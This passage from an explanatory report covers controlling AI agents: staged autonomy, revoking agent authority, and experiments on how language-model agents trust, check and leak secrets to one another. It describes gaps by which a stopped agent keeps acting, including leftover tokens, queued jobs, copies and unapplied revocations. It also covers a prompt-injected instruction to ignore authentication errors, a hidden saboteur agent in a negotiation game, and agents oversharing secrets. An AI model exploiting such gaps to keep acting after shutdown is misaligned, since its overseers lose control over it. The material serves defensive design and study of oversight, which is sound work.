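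IMDA is more specific than Article 14 about agents' permissions. Its rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It also advises companies to build limits into the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its instructions. The case studies illustrate these practices, but they rely largely on the companies' own accounts.

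### The junior-employee analogy

The Agentic Trust Framework uses job titles to encourage people to think of agents as "digital employees" who earn responsibility. Expanding an agent's autonomy in stages has advantages regardless of the titles. An agent that can only read and report can't place a bad order. At the approval stage, a person judges every piece of work, which gives the company information that most trust scores lack and shows staff where the agent tends to go wrong.

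Cheng and colleagues compare this with self-driving technology, where drivers used cruise control and lane-keeping for years and learned when to rely on them. The comparison is only partly helpful, because driving remains much the same task as the car takes over more of it, while the purchasing agent's next stage may involve contracts unlike any it has handled.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, expanded access to coding agents in stages rather than giving individual agents more autonomy. In October 2025 it gave the agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. During this phase it dealt with network configuration problems and reduced the load on approvers by letting agents run some commands without approval inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer). It then began extending access to other agencies. GovTech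 says it could fix these problems while few people were using the agents.

The analogy with employees is weakest for the waiting period. A trainee buyer learns from eight weeks of work, but the agent's model usually stays the same, though someone may have changed its instructions or memory. The company knows more about the agent by the end, but much of that knowledge goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model. Hu and Rong therefore recommend "non-accumulating trust", in which a major update puts the agent back on probation. IMDA similarly suggests that a new model may call for a full review.

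A strict version of this rule would conflict with the minimum periods. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to rise from Intern to Principal, so if the vendor replaced the model every 13 weeks and the agent started again each time, it would never reach Principal. The company would need a faster check, such as running its last 400 orders through the new model and examining every difference.

Job titles also suggest that an agent's skills are as even as a person's. A human senior buyer who can negotiate a frame contract can also count brake cables, but an agent may manage the contract and miscount the cables. IMDA warns that human-like design can affect the people who oversee agents. It cites no test of job titles, but a manager might well check a "Senior" agent's orders less closely than those of an agent called "ordering software".

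A company can keep the stages without the titles by assigning each stage to a specific task and model version. The purchasing agent might then order brake cables on its own, prepare frame contracts for approval, and have no access to suppliers' bank details.

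## Revoking an agent's authority

Revoking an agent's authority means withdrawing it so that it can no longer produce effects. If the purchasing manager notices a run of strange orders on Friday afternoon and shuts the agent down, its authority may still be in effect, because an agent that has worked for weeks has usually started many processes that can continue without it.

### What outlives a stopped agent

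Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call these leftovers *carriers*. The purchasing agent might leave five kinds:

- A derived credential: the agent gave a shipping agent part of its own permission, valid until Sunday.
- A queued job: a $4,800 order is waiting in a supplier's system.
- A scheduled task: a nightly job reorders brake cables whenever stock runs low.
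- A reservation: a supplier is holding 40 frames and will bill for them on Monday unless someone cancels.
- Delegated work: a negotiating agent at another company is still bargaining on the manufacturer's behalf.

Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can also survive after an agent loses access to the source. If the purchasing agent has already sent one supplier's confidential quote to another supplier, revoking the agent's authority will not undo the disclosure.

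### What the usual steps establish

Staff have four ordinary ways to stop an agent. The table draws largely on Zhu and Wang's comparison.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | The service running the task has received the request or tried to carry it out | Whether the work, and any tasks it started elsewhere, has stopped |
| End the process | One program has stopped | Credentials, schedules, queues and work on other systems |
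| Revoke an OAuth token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Services that don't ask the issuer, credentials derived from the token, orders already accepted |
| Let a credential expire | Services with correct clocks refuse it from then on | Everything the agent does before then, renewals, orders already accepted |

The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat cancellation as a request. This is sensible because remote work may already be impossible to stop, but it means an order may still be delivered after a reply of "cancelled". If a purchase request times out, the order may or may not have gone through, and trying again could buy the same goods twice.

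Revoking an agent's OAuth access token does not always end its access. Many systems give an agent a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. If staff cancel only the access token, the agent may obtain another within minutes.

### The cost of delay

Because many services accept a token until it expires, an agent can still take up to this many actions after a revocation:

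```
extra actions = actions per minute × (token lifetime + delay in reaching the issuer)
```

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute can take up to 100 more after its authority is revoked if it holds a five-minute token, or 1,200 if it holds a one-hour token. If news of the revocation takes 30 seconds to reach the issuer, the agent can get a new five-minute token just before the news arrives, which raises the total from 100 to 110. These are worst cases. The average for a five-minute token, without the delay, is about 50.

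One remedy is faster revocation. Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, describes a proposed standard under which every leaked key would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". At 20 actions a minute, a thief could still take 20 actions after the leak was found, plus any taken before.

The other remedy is to delay the action. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Alice's agent submits a $50,000 trade on a blockchain, and the trade must wait 64 blocks before it executes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If Alice revokes the agent's permission five blocks after the trade is submitted, the revocation is final at about block 25 and the trade fails. If she waits until block 50, the revocation becomes final at about block 70, which is probably too late to stop the trade.

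The manufacturer could similarly hold every order above $2,000 for ten minutes before sending it. The delay matters little when parts take weeks to arrive, but such a hold would be useless for an agent that trades shares.

### When one of two parties withdraws

Revocation is harder when an agent works for more than one party. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent and its warranty agent both authorise a shipping agent to book deliveries, and the shipping agent passes some of its authority to a customs agent. The purchasing agent then withdraws its permission.

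The simplest response is to remove the whole branch, meaning the shipping agent and everything below it. That revokes too much, because customers waiting for warranty replacements would no longer get them. But if the shipping agent is left alone, it could keep delivering the purchasing agent's suspicious orders while appearing to run on the warranty agent's permission.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose authority. Their system treats each delegation as a link in a graph that starts from trusted sources, here the manufacturer. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it:

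```
agents to revoke = agents reachable before the withdrawal
                   − agents reachable after it
```

If only the purchasing agent withdraws its authorisation, the shipping and customs agents keep their authority because a path still reaches them through the warranty agent. If the warranty agent had never authorised the shipping agent, both would lose their authority. The customs agent would lose its authority even if it belonged to another company, where a search of the manufacturer's own records would miss it.

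Withdrawals that happen together should be checked together. If the purchasing and warranty agents both withdraw, checking each withdrawal separately finds no agent to revoke, because each time the other path seems to remain. Checking them together shows that both the shipping agent and the customs agent should be revoked. In a test of about 40,000 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. Such mistakes are most likely in an emergency, when staff cancel many permissions at once.

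Liu and colleagues also replayed delegations from 500 runs of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA always preserved the agent, whereas removing the branch always cut it off. Both results follow from the definitions, so they confirm that the software works as designed. They don't show how often companies share agents, because Liu and colleagues designed the workloads.

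Under VERA's formula, either party's permission is enough. If the manufacturer requires both purchasing and finance to approve a payment agent, losing either approval should end the agent's authority, so the formula would need to change. VERA also leaves it to other systems to decide what happens to jobs the shipping agent has already started for the purchasing agent, and to notify everyone who must act on a revocation.

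### A revocation that never takes effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, distinguish six stages in revoking an agent's authority. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver stores the message. Then every gateway (the software that checks an agent's calls before they reach a tool) must apply the revocation, and finally no forbidden action may take effect. If a dashboard shows success after the fourth stage, some gateways may still not have applied the revocation, and forbidden actions may still take effect.

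One experiment tested revocation on 16 cloud servers, with two receivers that each passed revocations on to four gateways. When the connection between one receiver and its gateways was blocked, both receivers still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 later calls changed a file or a database. With the connection working, none did. The 112 calls were exactly those that the design had assigned to the disconnected gateways, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

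A second experiment used a live agent, which could react to each result. When every gateway had applied the revocation, the agent attempted 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. When some gateways had not applied it, 344 calls went through and 145 changes took effect.

Missing confirmations are also ambiguous. Abak (2026) points out in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, that a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that a stop instruction failed to arrive. A manager who gets no reply therefore has to check the service itself.

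### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Another design removes the need to deliver a revocation at all. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, makes a worker agent's credential depend on regular signals from the parent agent that created it:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the current time period. This is the *heartbeat*.
2. The worker attaches a recent heartbeat to each request, along with its own signature.
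3. The service checks both signatures, using a stored copy of the parent's public key, and compares the heartbeat with its own clock.
4. If the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old, the service refuses the request.

When someone stops the parent, its heartbeats stop too, and every worker below it loses access within about 40 seconds. That total includes the 30 seconds allowed, up to ten more because the system counts time in ten-second steps, and any error in the service's clock. The service doesn't need to contact anyone to cut off access, so this works even if the network fails.

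Deochake tested heartbeat-based revocation with five workers built on GPT-4o-mini. After the parent stopped, workers with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in 45 seconds, and the tokens still had almost an hour left. Workers that needed heartbeats made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. It tried ten more calls, and the system refused them all.

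The paper describes its 40-second limit as 90 times shorter than OAuth's, but that comparison assumes one-hour tokens. Compared with a five-minute token, it is 7.5 times shorter. For an agent taking 20 actions a minute, this reduces the maximum number of actions after revocation from 100 to about 13. That is still useful, especially because the company doesn't have to reissue credentials every few minutes.

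The main disadvantage is that a service can't distinguish a revoked parent from a broken connection. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. But real outages tend to affect many messages at once, and 40 seconds without heartbeats freezes every worker. Operators can allow a longer grace period or give workers heartbeats in advance, but both let workers act for longer after a shutdown.

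Some systems respond less severely when an agent goes silent. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent as unreachable after two and a half missed intervals and alerts anyone monitoring it. This is better suited to an agent that prepares reports, because losing an hour's work may do more harm than letting the agent continue.

Heartbeats don't help until someone stops the parent, because a parent that has started placing absurd orders keeps sending heartbeats. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats until services receive an instruction to reject the key. Like the other methods so far, heartbeats control only new requests, so they can't remove the $4,800 order from the supplier's queue.

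### Retiring a grant everywhere it can act

Zhu and Wang try to establish that a withdrawn permission can't cause anything further. Their protocol, published in September 2026, follows one grant of authority from its source to every service where it could have an effect. For the purchasing agent, it would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer marks the agent's grant as retired. From then on, nobody can use it to issue a credential or delegate work.
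2. Each supplier and payment service installs a barrier, a rule that rejects any action relying on the retired grant.
3. Each service lists what it has already accepted under the grant and what is still open.
4. The manufacturer matches every message sent under the grant with one final result: accepted, refused or expired.
5. A verifier combines the reports and returns one of three verdicts: finished, not finished or cannot tell.

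The first two steps can't happen at the same moment. Suppose the manufacturer retires the grant at 4:00:00 p.m. and a supplier's barrier is in place at 4:00:07. If an order sent earlier arrives at 4:00:04, the supplier may accept it but must later issue a receipt that places it before the barrier. The supplier refuses another that arrives at 4:00:09. Whether an order came before the barrier depends on the sequence of events in the supplier's own log, so the two companies' clocks don't need to agree.

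The fourth step is necessary because two accurate reports can mislead when combined. The agent's outbox may be empty because it has just sent an order, while the supplier's inbox is empty because the order hasn't arrived. Both systems report that nothing is pending, but the order goes through a second later.

The protocol also deals with the jobs that VERA leaves open. The shipping agent may continue a delivery only if the warranty agent's grant covers it and the system explicitly moves it to that grant. A customer's replacement wheel might qualify, but the purchasing agent's suspicious frames would not, so the shipping agent has to stop delivering them even though it keeps running.

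A verdict of "finished" requires complete evidence. If a supplier reports an open order, the verdict is "not finished". If no supplier reports a problem but one hasn't answered, the verdict is "cannot tell", however long the manufacturer waits.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases whose expected outcomes they had specified in advance. In each of the main comparisons, a worker had already scheduled an action when the attempt to stop it began:

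| What the controller did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the grant, with no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the grant and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Did both, then restarted the system | 1 | Refused |
| Did both, while another process had out-of-date records | 1 | Refused |

All 17 outcomes matched Zhu and Wang's expectations, including the cases where they expected the method to fail. A separate program confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The comparison is good evidence that the barrier itself stops late actions. But the tests used a local ledger and contacted no outside service, so they don't show whether real suppliers could or would install the barriers.

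The protocol's biggest practical weakness is that some services offer no way to list pending work or block a particular grant. From outside, a supplier with nothing left to do can then look the same as one with an order due to go out on Monday, and no amount of checking can justify a verdict of "finished". A manufacturer with 40 suppliers would probably get "cannot tell" most of the time. It could do better by sending all payments through one gateway that it controls and placing the barrier there. Suppliers might still ship unwanted frames, but the agent could no longer pay for them.

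The protocol also does not undo earlier actions. If the supplier accepted an order before its barrier was in place, the manufacturer has to cancel the order, return the goods or pay for them.

### Copies, new versions and rollbacks

Revoking an agent's authority is harder when the agent exists in several versions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that can change their own code, copy themselves and return to earlier versions. Their basic rule is that none of these steps may create new authority.

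Suppose the purchasing agent has a monthly budget of $20,000 and has spent $12,000. If the company makes two copies and each inherits the remaining $8,000, they could spend $16,000 between them. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the copies must divide the $8,000. Dividing other permissions takes more care. If one copy may read confidential quotes and the other may email outsiders, together they can leak a quote, although neither could do so alone. The company therefore has to authorise the complete action, here sending a particular quote to a particular recipient.

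The company should replace one version of an agent with another in a single step. If it activates the new version and then disables the old one, a crash in between leaves both versions able to place orders. In Zhu and Wang's design, one entry in a central ledger makes both changes.

Revoking the original agent's authority also revokes every copy whose authority came from it. A copy on a sleeping laptop doesn't receive the revocation message, but services check which agent it came from when it next tries to act, and refuse it. This requires a complete record of which copy came from which. An unregistered copy with its own stolen password would keep its access.

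Restoring an agent's last working version after a bad update may also restore its old permissions and budget, if the system simply restores everything. Zhu and Wang treat the restored version as a new agent that needs fresh authorisation, even if its code is identical to the old one. Money already spent still counts against the budget, so the restored purchasing agent has $8,000 for the rest of the month.

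Their prototype made all 32 decisions they had specified in advance and passed tests with deliberate crashes at 16 points. The rules would also suit ordinary model updates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists a changed model or prompt among the reasons to revoke an agent's credentials, along with corrupted memory, leaked credentials and unusual call patterns.

### Who can revoke

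Several parties can stop an agent, but each controls a different part of it.

| Party | What it can withdraw | What it may be unable to stop |
|---|---|---|
| User | The permission that the user gave | Permissions from other people |
| Deployer, such as the manufacturer | The agent's process, credentials and delegations | Orders that suppliers have accepted |
| Platform, such as an identity or payment service | The agent's account on that platform | Credentials from other issuers |
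| Model provider | Access to a model that it hosts | Queued work, or a model running on someone else's computers |
| Regulator | Legal permission to offer or use the agent | Anything, until a company carries out the order |

Regulators rarely hold any of the keys, so they depend on the other parties to act. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Action at this level is powerful, but it affects careful users as well as careless ones. Similarly, a model provider that closes a company's account stops the purchasing agent from planning, along with the company's other agents that use the account. The nightly reorder job may still run because it doesn't need the model.

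Users need to be able to revoke an agent's access without losing access to their own accounts. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving each agent its own credential, linked to the user's account but separately revocable. Companies also need to know whom to contact when an agent goes wrong. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the practice of keeping a registry with a named owner for every agent identity. Each owner needs a deputy, because an agent can also go wrong when its owner is off work.

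In VERA, only the party that granted a permission can sign its withdrawal, which stops a competitor from cutting off a purchasing agent by forging a withdrawal. But this rule would be dangerous as the only way to stop an agent, since the grantor may be asleep or the source of the problem. A supplier can always refuse the agent's orders on its own system. Inside a company, it makes sense to let many people pause an agent but only a few retire it permanently or restore it.

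*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, in common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but may leave its *apparent authority* intact. A principal who has presented someone as their agent can remain bound to an outsider who deals with that agent in good faith and doesn't know about the revocation. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English court held a man liable for goods his agent bought from a trader after the man's insanity had ended the agent's actual authority, because the trader had no notice of the insanity.

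If courts apply this principle to software, the manufacturer could owe money for an order that its agent had no right to place. The manufacturer should therefore tell suppliers directly when it revokes the agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends recording when each supplier received the notice, and agreeing in advance who bears any loss before then.

### When revocation is a mistake

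Stopping a healthy agent also does damage. The manufacturer may run out of brake cables, or the agent may have paid for frames but not yet arranged their delivery. Let p be the chance that the agent really has gone wrong, F the cost of stopping it by mistake, and H the harm that stopping it would prevent. Stopping is worthwhile on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, or:

```
p > F / (F + H)
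```

Suppose stopping an agent by mistake costs $3,000. If a hijacked agent could spend another $60,000 before anyone investigates, the manager should stop the agent when the chance of a hijacking is above about 5%. If the suspected problem is that the agent's price comparisons are getting slightly worse, at a cost of $1,000 over the same period, the threshold is 75%, and it makes more sense to investigate first. The manager can only guess at these numbers, but even rough guesses show that alarms need different thresholds.

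Companies can also limit the harm from revoking an agent's authority by mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes four states for an agent's credentials: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension blocks the agent but keeps its records and configuration, so staff can quickly restore it after a false alarm. Retirement is permanent but also preserves the records, which investigators may need. Revoking a single delegation, rather than that delegation and all those below it, also limits the damage to agents that others depend on.

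Attackers can exploit heartbeats, much as they can exploit trust scores, by blocking the signals for 40 seconds, which freezes a whole team of agents. Freezing a team is usually better than letting a rogue one continue, but for an agent that controls a hospital's oxygen supply, a sudden stop could be the worst outcome. That kind of agent needs a safe fallback, such as handing control to a person or a simpler program.

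### Restoring authority

Zhu and Wang's protocol never reactivates a retired grant, so the purchasing agent needs a new one even after the manager has found out why it placed strange orders. Switching the old credential back on would be the quickest way to get the agent working again, but an old order that was stuck in transit could then become valid weeks later.

Their two protocols suggest a sensible procedure for restoring authority, although neither paper tests one in a company:

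1. Account for the old grant. Staff settle or block whatever the agent left behind, and list any service that couldn't confirm it had finished.
2. Identify and remove the cause, which might be a malicious instruction still in the agent's memory.
3. Have someone independent check the repair. In Zhu and Wang's design for changing agents, a new version can't certify itself, and approvals from other accounts under its control don't count.
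4. Issue a new grant with narrower limits. The agent keeps only what remains of its budget and doesn't regain the right to delegate until it needs it.
5. Tell the suppliers and other agents which credential is now valid, so that they don't accept the old one or refuse the new one.

The conditions for restoring an agent's authority should depend on why it was revoked. If the only problem was a network outage that interrupted the agent's heartbeats, the company can restore its authority within minutes. If the agent was hijacked through a supplier's email, staff should test the repaired agent against the same attack before letting it read outside email again. The manager might then approve each order for a while, starting with brake cables. If nobody can find the cause, the safest choice is to keep the agent away from payments altogether.

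## Experiments on how AI agents trust one another

When the purchasing agent asks another agent to rank suppliers, it can accept the ranking or spend time and money checking it. Credentials and revocation rules leave that choice to the agent. Since 2025, researchers have put language models into games and simulated workplaces to see how they make this choice.

### A game in which checking costs a coin

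In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen of MIT had four agents try to escape from a room. The password has four parts, and each agent knows only one of the four arithmetic puzzles that produce them. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can:

- pass;
- pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently;
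- submit a password, choosing whose answers to rely on.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If no agent submits a password, one is killed at random. Each agent starts with four coins, and its score is the number it has left if it escapes and zero otherwise.

Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that makes it right or wrong in particular games. Nobody tells the others when D is wrong, so they can only infer it when agents endorse conflicting answers or when an agent that relied on D dies.

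Some models check often regardless of what their partners do, so the number of checks alone doesn't distinguish caution from distrust. Chen compared each model with the same model with no memory of earlier games. If the model paid for fewer checks when it had a memory, Chen counted the difference as trust.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With memory and a reliable D | With memory, after D fails in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at D: no memory, then after the failure |
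|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7%, 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3%, 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24%, 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26%, 22% |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by 58% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by less, and this reduction is reported as statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash still made nearly six checks a game, regardless of how often its teammates had been right.

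After D failed once, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the team, including teammates that had made no mistakes. Sonnet checked about as often after the failure (2.19 checks a game) as it did with a partner that never failed (2.20). Both Claude models singled D out only after it failed twice in a row.

The spacing of D's failures also affected how the models divided their checks. In the games D got right, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, and 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed. Chen suggests that the models keep a compressed summary of each partner, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable". If so, one brief outage could leave a company's agents suspicious of a component long after it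 was repaired.

### Why the model that checked most did worst

GPT-5.1 scored highest in all six versions of the game, with 2.60 to 3.80 coins per agent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, with 0.69 to 1.17. In the versions where D sometimes failed, Flash's agents survived only 44% of the time, and 99% of their deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. The cost of checking explains only part of the gap, because even with free checks, Flash's agents would have averaged at most 4 × 0.44 = 1.76 coins at that survival rate.

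So more checking was not safer here, but that follows largely from the rules. An agent that checks cannot submit a password in the same round, and if everyone checks, somebody dies. Suppose all four agents are alive, nobody else is about to act, and one check would settle all doubt. If q is the chance that the current password is wrong, an agent with four coins can expect:

```
submit now:    (1 − q) × 4 coins
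check first:   3/4 × 3 coins = 2.25 coins
```

Checking first is worthwhile only if q is above 44%. That threshold would fall to 25% if waiting were harmless, and to 2.5% if a check also cost only a tenth of a coin. The purchasing agent is usually closest to the last case, because it can confirm a $4,800 order for a few cents, and parts that take weeks to arrive can wait another hour. An agent that has to shut a leaking valve is closer to Chen's game, where waiting does harm.

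The ranking of the models between the extremes depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable (3.79 coins) but fell to 1.92 after two early failures, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

The experiment was small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. The puzzles used only one- and two-digit numbers, and newer models have since superseded the six tested. D also never adapted, whereas a real cheat could wait to cheat until the checks stopped.

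Part of the drop in checking may also reflect a better routine rather than trust in any particular partner. Agents with memory learn to finish games quickly, and shorter games leave fewer rounds for checking. One Opus agent explained that earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in a single round.

### Whether a check is worth its price

Counting an agent's checks doesn't show whether it checked the right number of times. To find out, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios for *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* The rules of each scenario specify every probability and cost, so a program can calculate the best decision. Each scenario involves three decisions in a row. Chu and Huang tested seven models, most newer than those in the escape game.

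In 74 scenarios, each model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began. The test was worth its price in 42 of them. In the other 32, Claude Sonnet 5 still bought the test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046. Together, the models bought 108 tests that were not worth the price, and 61 of these had no value even before the fee, because no result could have improved a later decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the opposite mistake and skipped eight of the 42 worthwhile tests.

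Several models were worse at learning from ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both is slightly cheaper at first, but the agent then learns only that at least one route worked. Over three rounds, following one adviser first costs 8.68 on average, while reserving both first costs 9.28. Claude Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving in 14 of 15 scenarios of this kind, but it bought an audit in all seven related scenarios where an audit offered similar information. A company that looked only at the audits would therefore overestimate how well this model finds out whom to trust.

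GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so at least one model can be well calibrated when it is given all the odds. But the purchasing agent has to estimate how often a shipping agent fails, which is probably the harder part.

Better information about partners didn't reliably help the weaker models. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also told each model the exact probability that each partner was reliable. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones.

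### Choosing partners by reputation

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found a similar gap in negotiations. Five agents negotiate a series of projects, and a deal needs four votes. One agent wants every negotiation to fail but must hide this behind plausible objections. After each game, the others update their trust in every participant, using either a beta score or criteria that the researchers or the model supplied.

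The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Agreement rates rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the researchers also told agents how to use their trust scores when proposing and voting. Identifying the saboteur may not have been enough partly because agents couldn't expel it. They could only ignore its arguments, and it could still block a deal if just one honest agent voted with it.

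A higher agreement rate is not always better. Without trust scores, one version of GPT-5.4-mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but its rate of invalid deals was 67.8%. In those deals, an agent accepted less than it would have received by walking away. A company testing agents this way should count only the good deals.

*CoopEval* (2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation between models and found that reputation worked significantly less well than having the same two agents meet repeatedly. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. This is the reverse of requiring newcomers to earn trust, and it would give an agent a reason to abandon an identity with a good reputation. Adding information about the earlier behaviour behind a partner's record slightly reduced cooperation.

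A market makes an agent's record harder to interpret. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) builds a market in which 25 agents hire one another for tasks such as coding and data analysis. Buyers choose contractors by price, proposal and reputation. After seeing the work, a buyer must pay at least half the agreed price but can choose whether to pay the rest. The agents settled into roles as buyers or contractors and formed reciprocal trading relationships, but payment problems persisted.

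A contractor's reputation in this market is the average share of the agreed price that buyers have paid it. A stingy buyer can therefore damage the record of a contractor that did good work. Buyers don't see the objective score for the work before paying, so even an honest buyer can pay too much or too little. The purchasing agent would need to know who had rated a shipping agent, and how those raters usually paid, before relying on its reputation.

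### After a betrayal

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do after one has exploited another. The researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets no penalty and the other gets 10. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had ended, let each apologise, and then asked for their next moves.

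GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after exploiting a partner, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. Their partners cooperated less often, 66% and 46% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73% of cases when it had apologised and 41% when it had not. Mistral Large 3 showed the opposite pattern after both agents had defected, cooperating 49% of the time following an apology and 94% of the time without one.

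In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty. The next table covers cases in which the apologising agent had exploited its partner.

| Model | Cases with compensation, out of 30 | Both agents then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 |

Claude did better when it apologized without paying compensation, and nine of its 16 such apologies led to mutual cooperation. The agents chose when to offer compensation, so this doesn't show that compensation backfires. But it does mean that neither an apology nor a payment reliably predicts what an unfamiliar model will do next.

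Some apparent bad faith may be confusion. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. The agents had also only read about the betrayal in their prompt, and the experiment ended after one more move.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a demonstration in which each agent picks a quantity, and a larger choice by one reduces the other's profit. When the researchers made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other retaliated by choosing 5.0. A round later, they cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, and the other ended its retaliation by returning to 3.75.

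A longer memory can make agents less forgiving, and *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that it reduced cooperation. In a three-player game, an agent that remembered two rounds kept trying to cooperate even when both of its partners remembered 80. A short memory helps two honest agents recover from a mistake, but it also lets a cheat exploit the same agent every few rounds.

### Trusting a partner with too much

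An agent that trusts its partners may tell them more than they need to know. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, using 1,488 conversations between agents that held sensitive information and agents that asked for help. In one example, a project manager's agent needs the staffing cost for next quarter's budget. The total payroll would be enough, but the other agent may add names, salaries and home addresses.

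The researchers varied trust through the prompt, for example by telling the agent that it didn't trust Jay at all or that it trusted Jay "very much". They then measured how often the agent disclosed more than the task required:

| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

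The software that connected the agents also affected how often they disclosed too much. In AutoGen, another agent framework, DeepSeek did so in 38% of conversations even at low trust, and in 56% at high trust.

Xu and colleagues report that trust helps agents complete tasks together but also makes them leak secrets, which they call the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox. Their evidence for the leaks is much stronger than their evidence for the benefit. For Llama-3-8B, they report task success rates of 5%, 22% and 71%, which are identical to its leak rates. In several scenes, the asking agent's goal is to get the secret itself, such as the password to a warehouse, so the other agent can help only by leaking it.

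Some of the disclosures may be reasonable. In one scene, a gold warehouse is on fire, and an employee needs the password to help move the gold. A sensible manager might well give the password to someone they trusted, but the study counts any sensitive disclosure as a leak.

The agents in these conversations trusted others because a prompt told them to, and trust earned over months of work might have a different effect. The results are still a warning for companies that put trust scores into prompts. Telling the purchasing agent that a shipping agent scores 0.98 could make it share suppliers' confidential quotes more freely.

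The researchers tried two defences. The first splits each secret among several agents, so that no single agent can give it away. At high trust, this cut Llama-3-8B's leak rate from 71% to 38%, but the rate at low trust rose from 5% to 15% because the strict scoring also counted some of the extra messages. The second adds a guardian agent that coaches the agent holding the secret and checks its messages before they are sent. This cut the high-trust rate to 36%. For both models tested, more than a third of high-trust conversations still leaked under either defence.

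### Tying each permission to current trust

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose to solve the paradox by recalculating an agent's permissions after every interaction. Their software keeps five scores, for the accuracy of the agent's claims, its conduct, how well it keeps to its role, its accountability to others and its compliance with the organisation's rules. It works as follows:

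1. Separate checks update each score. Old evidence fades, and in the test a failure counted three times as much as a success.
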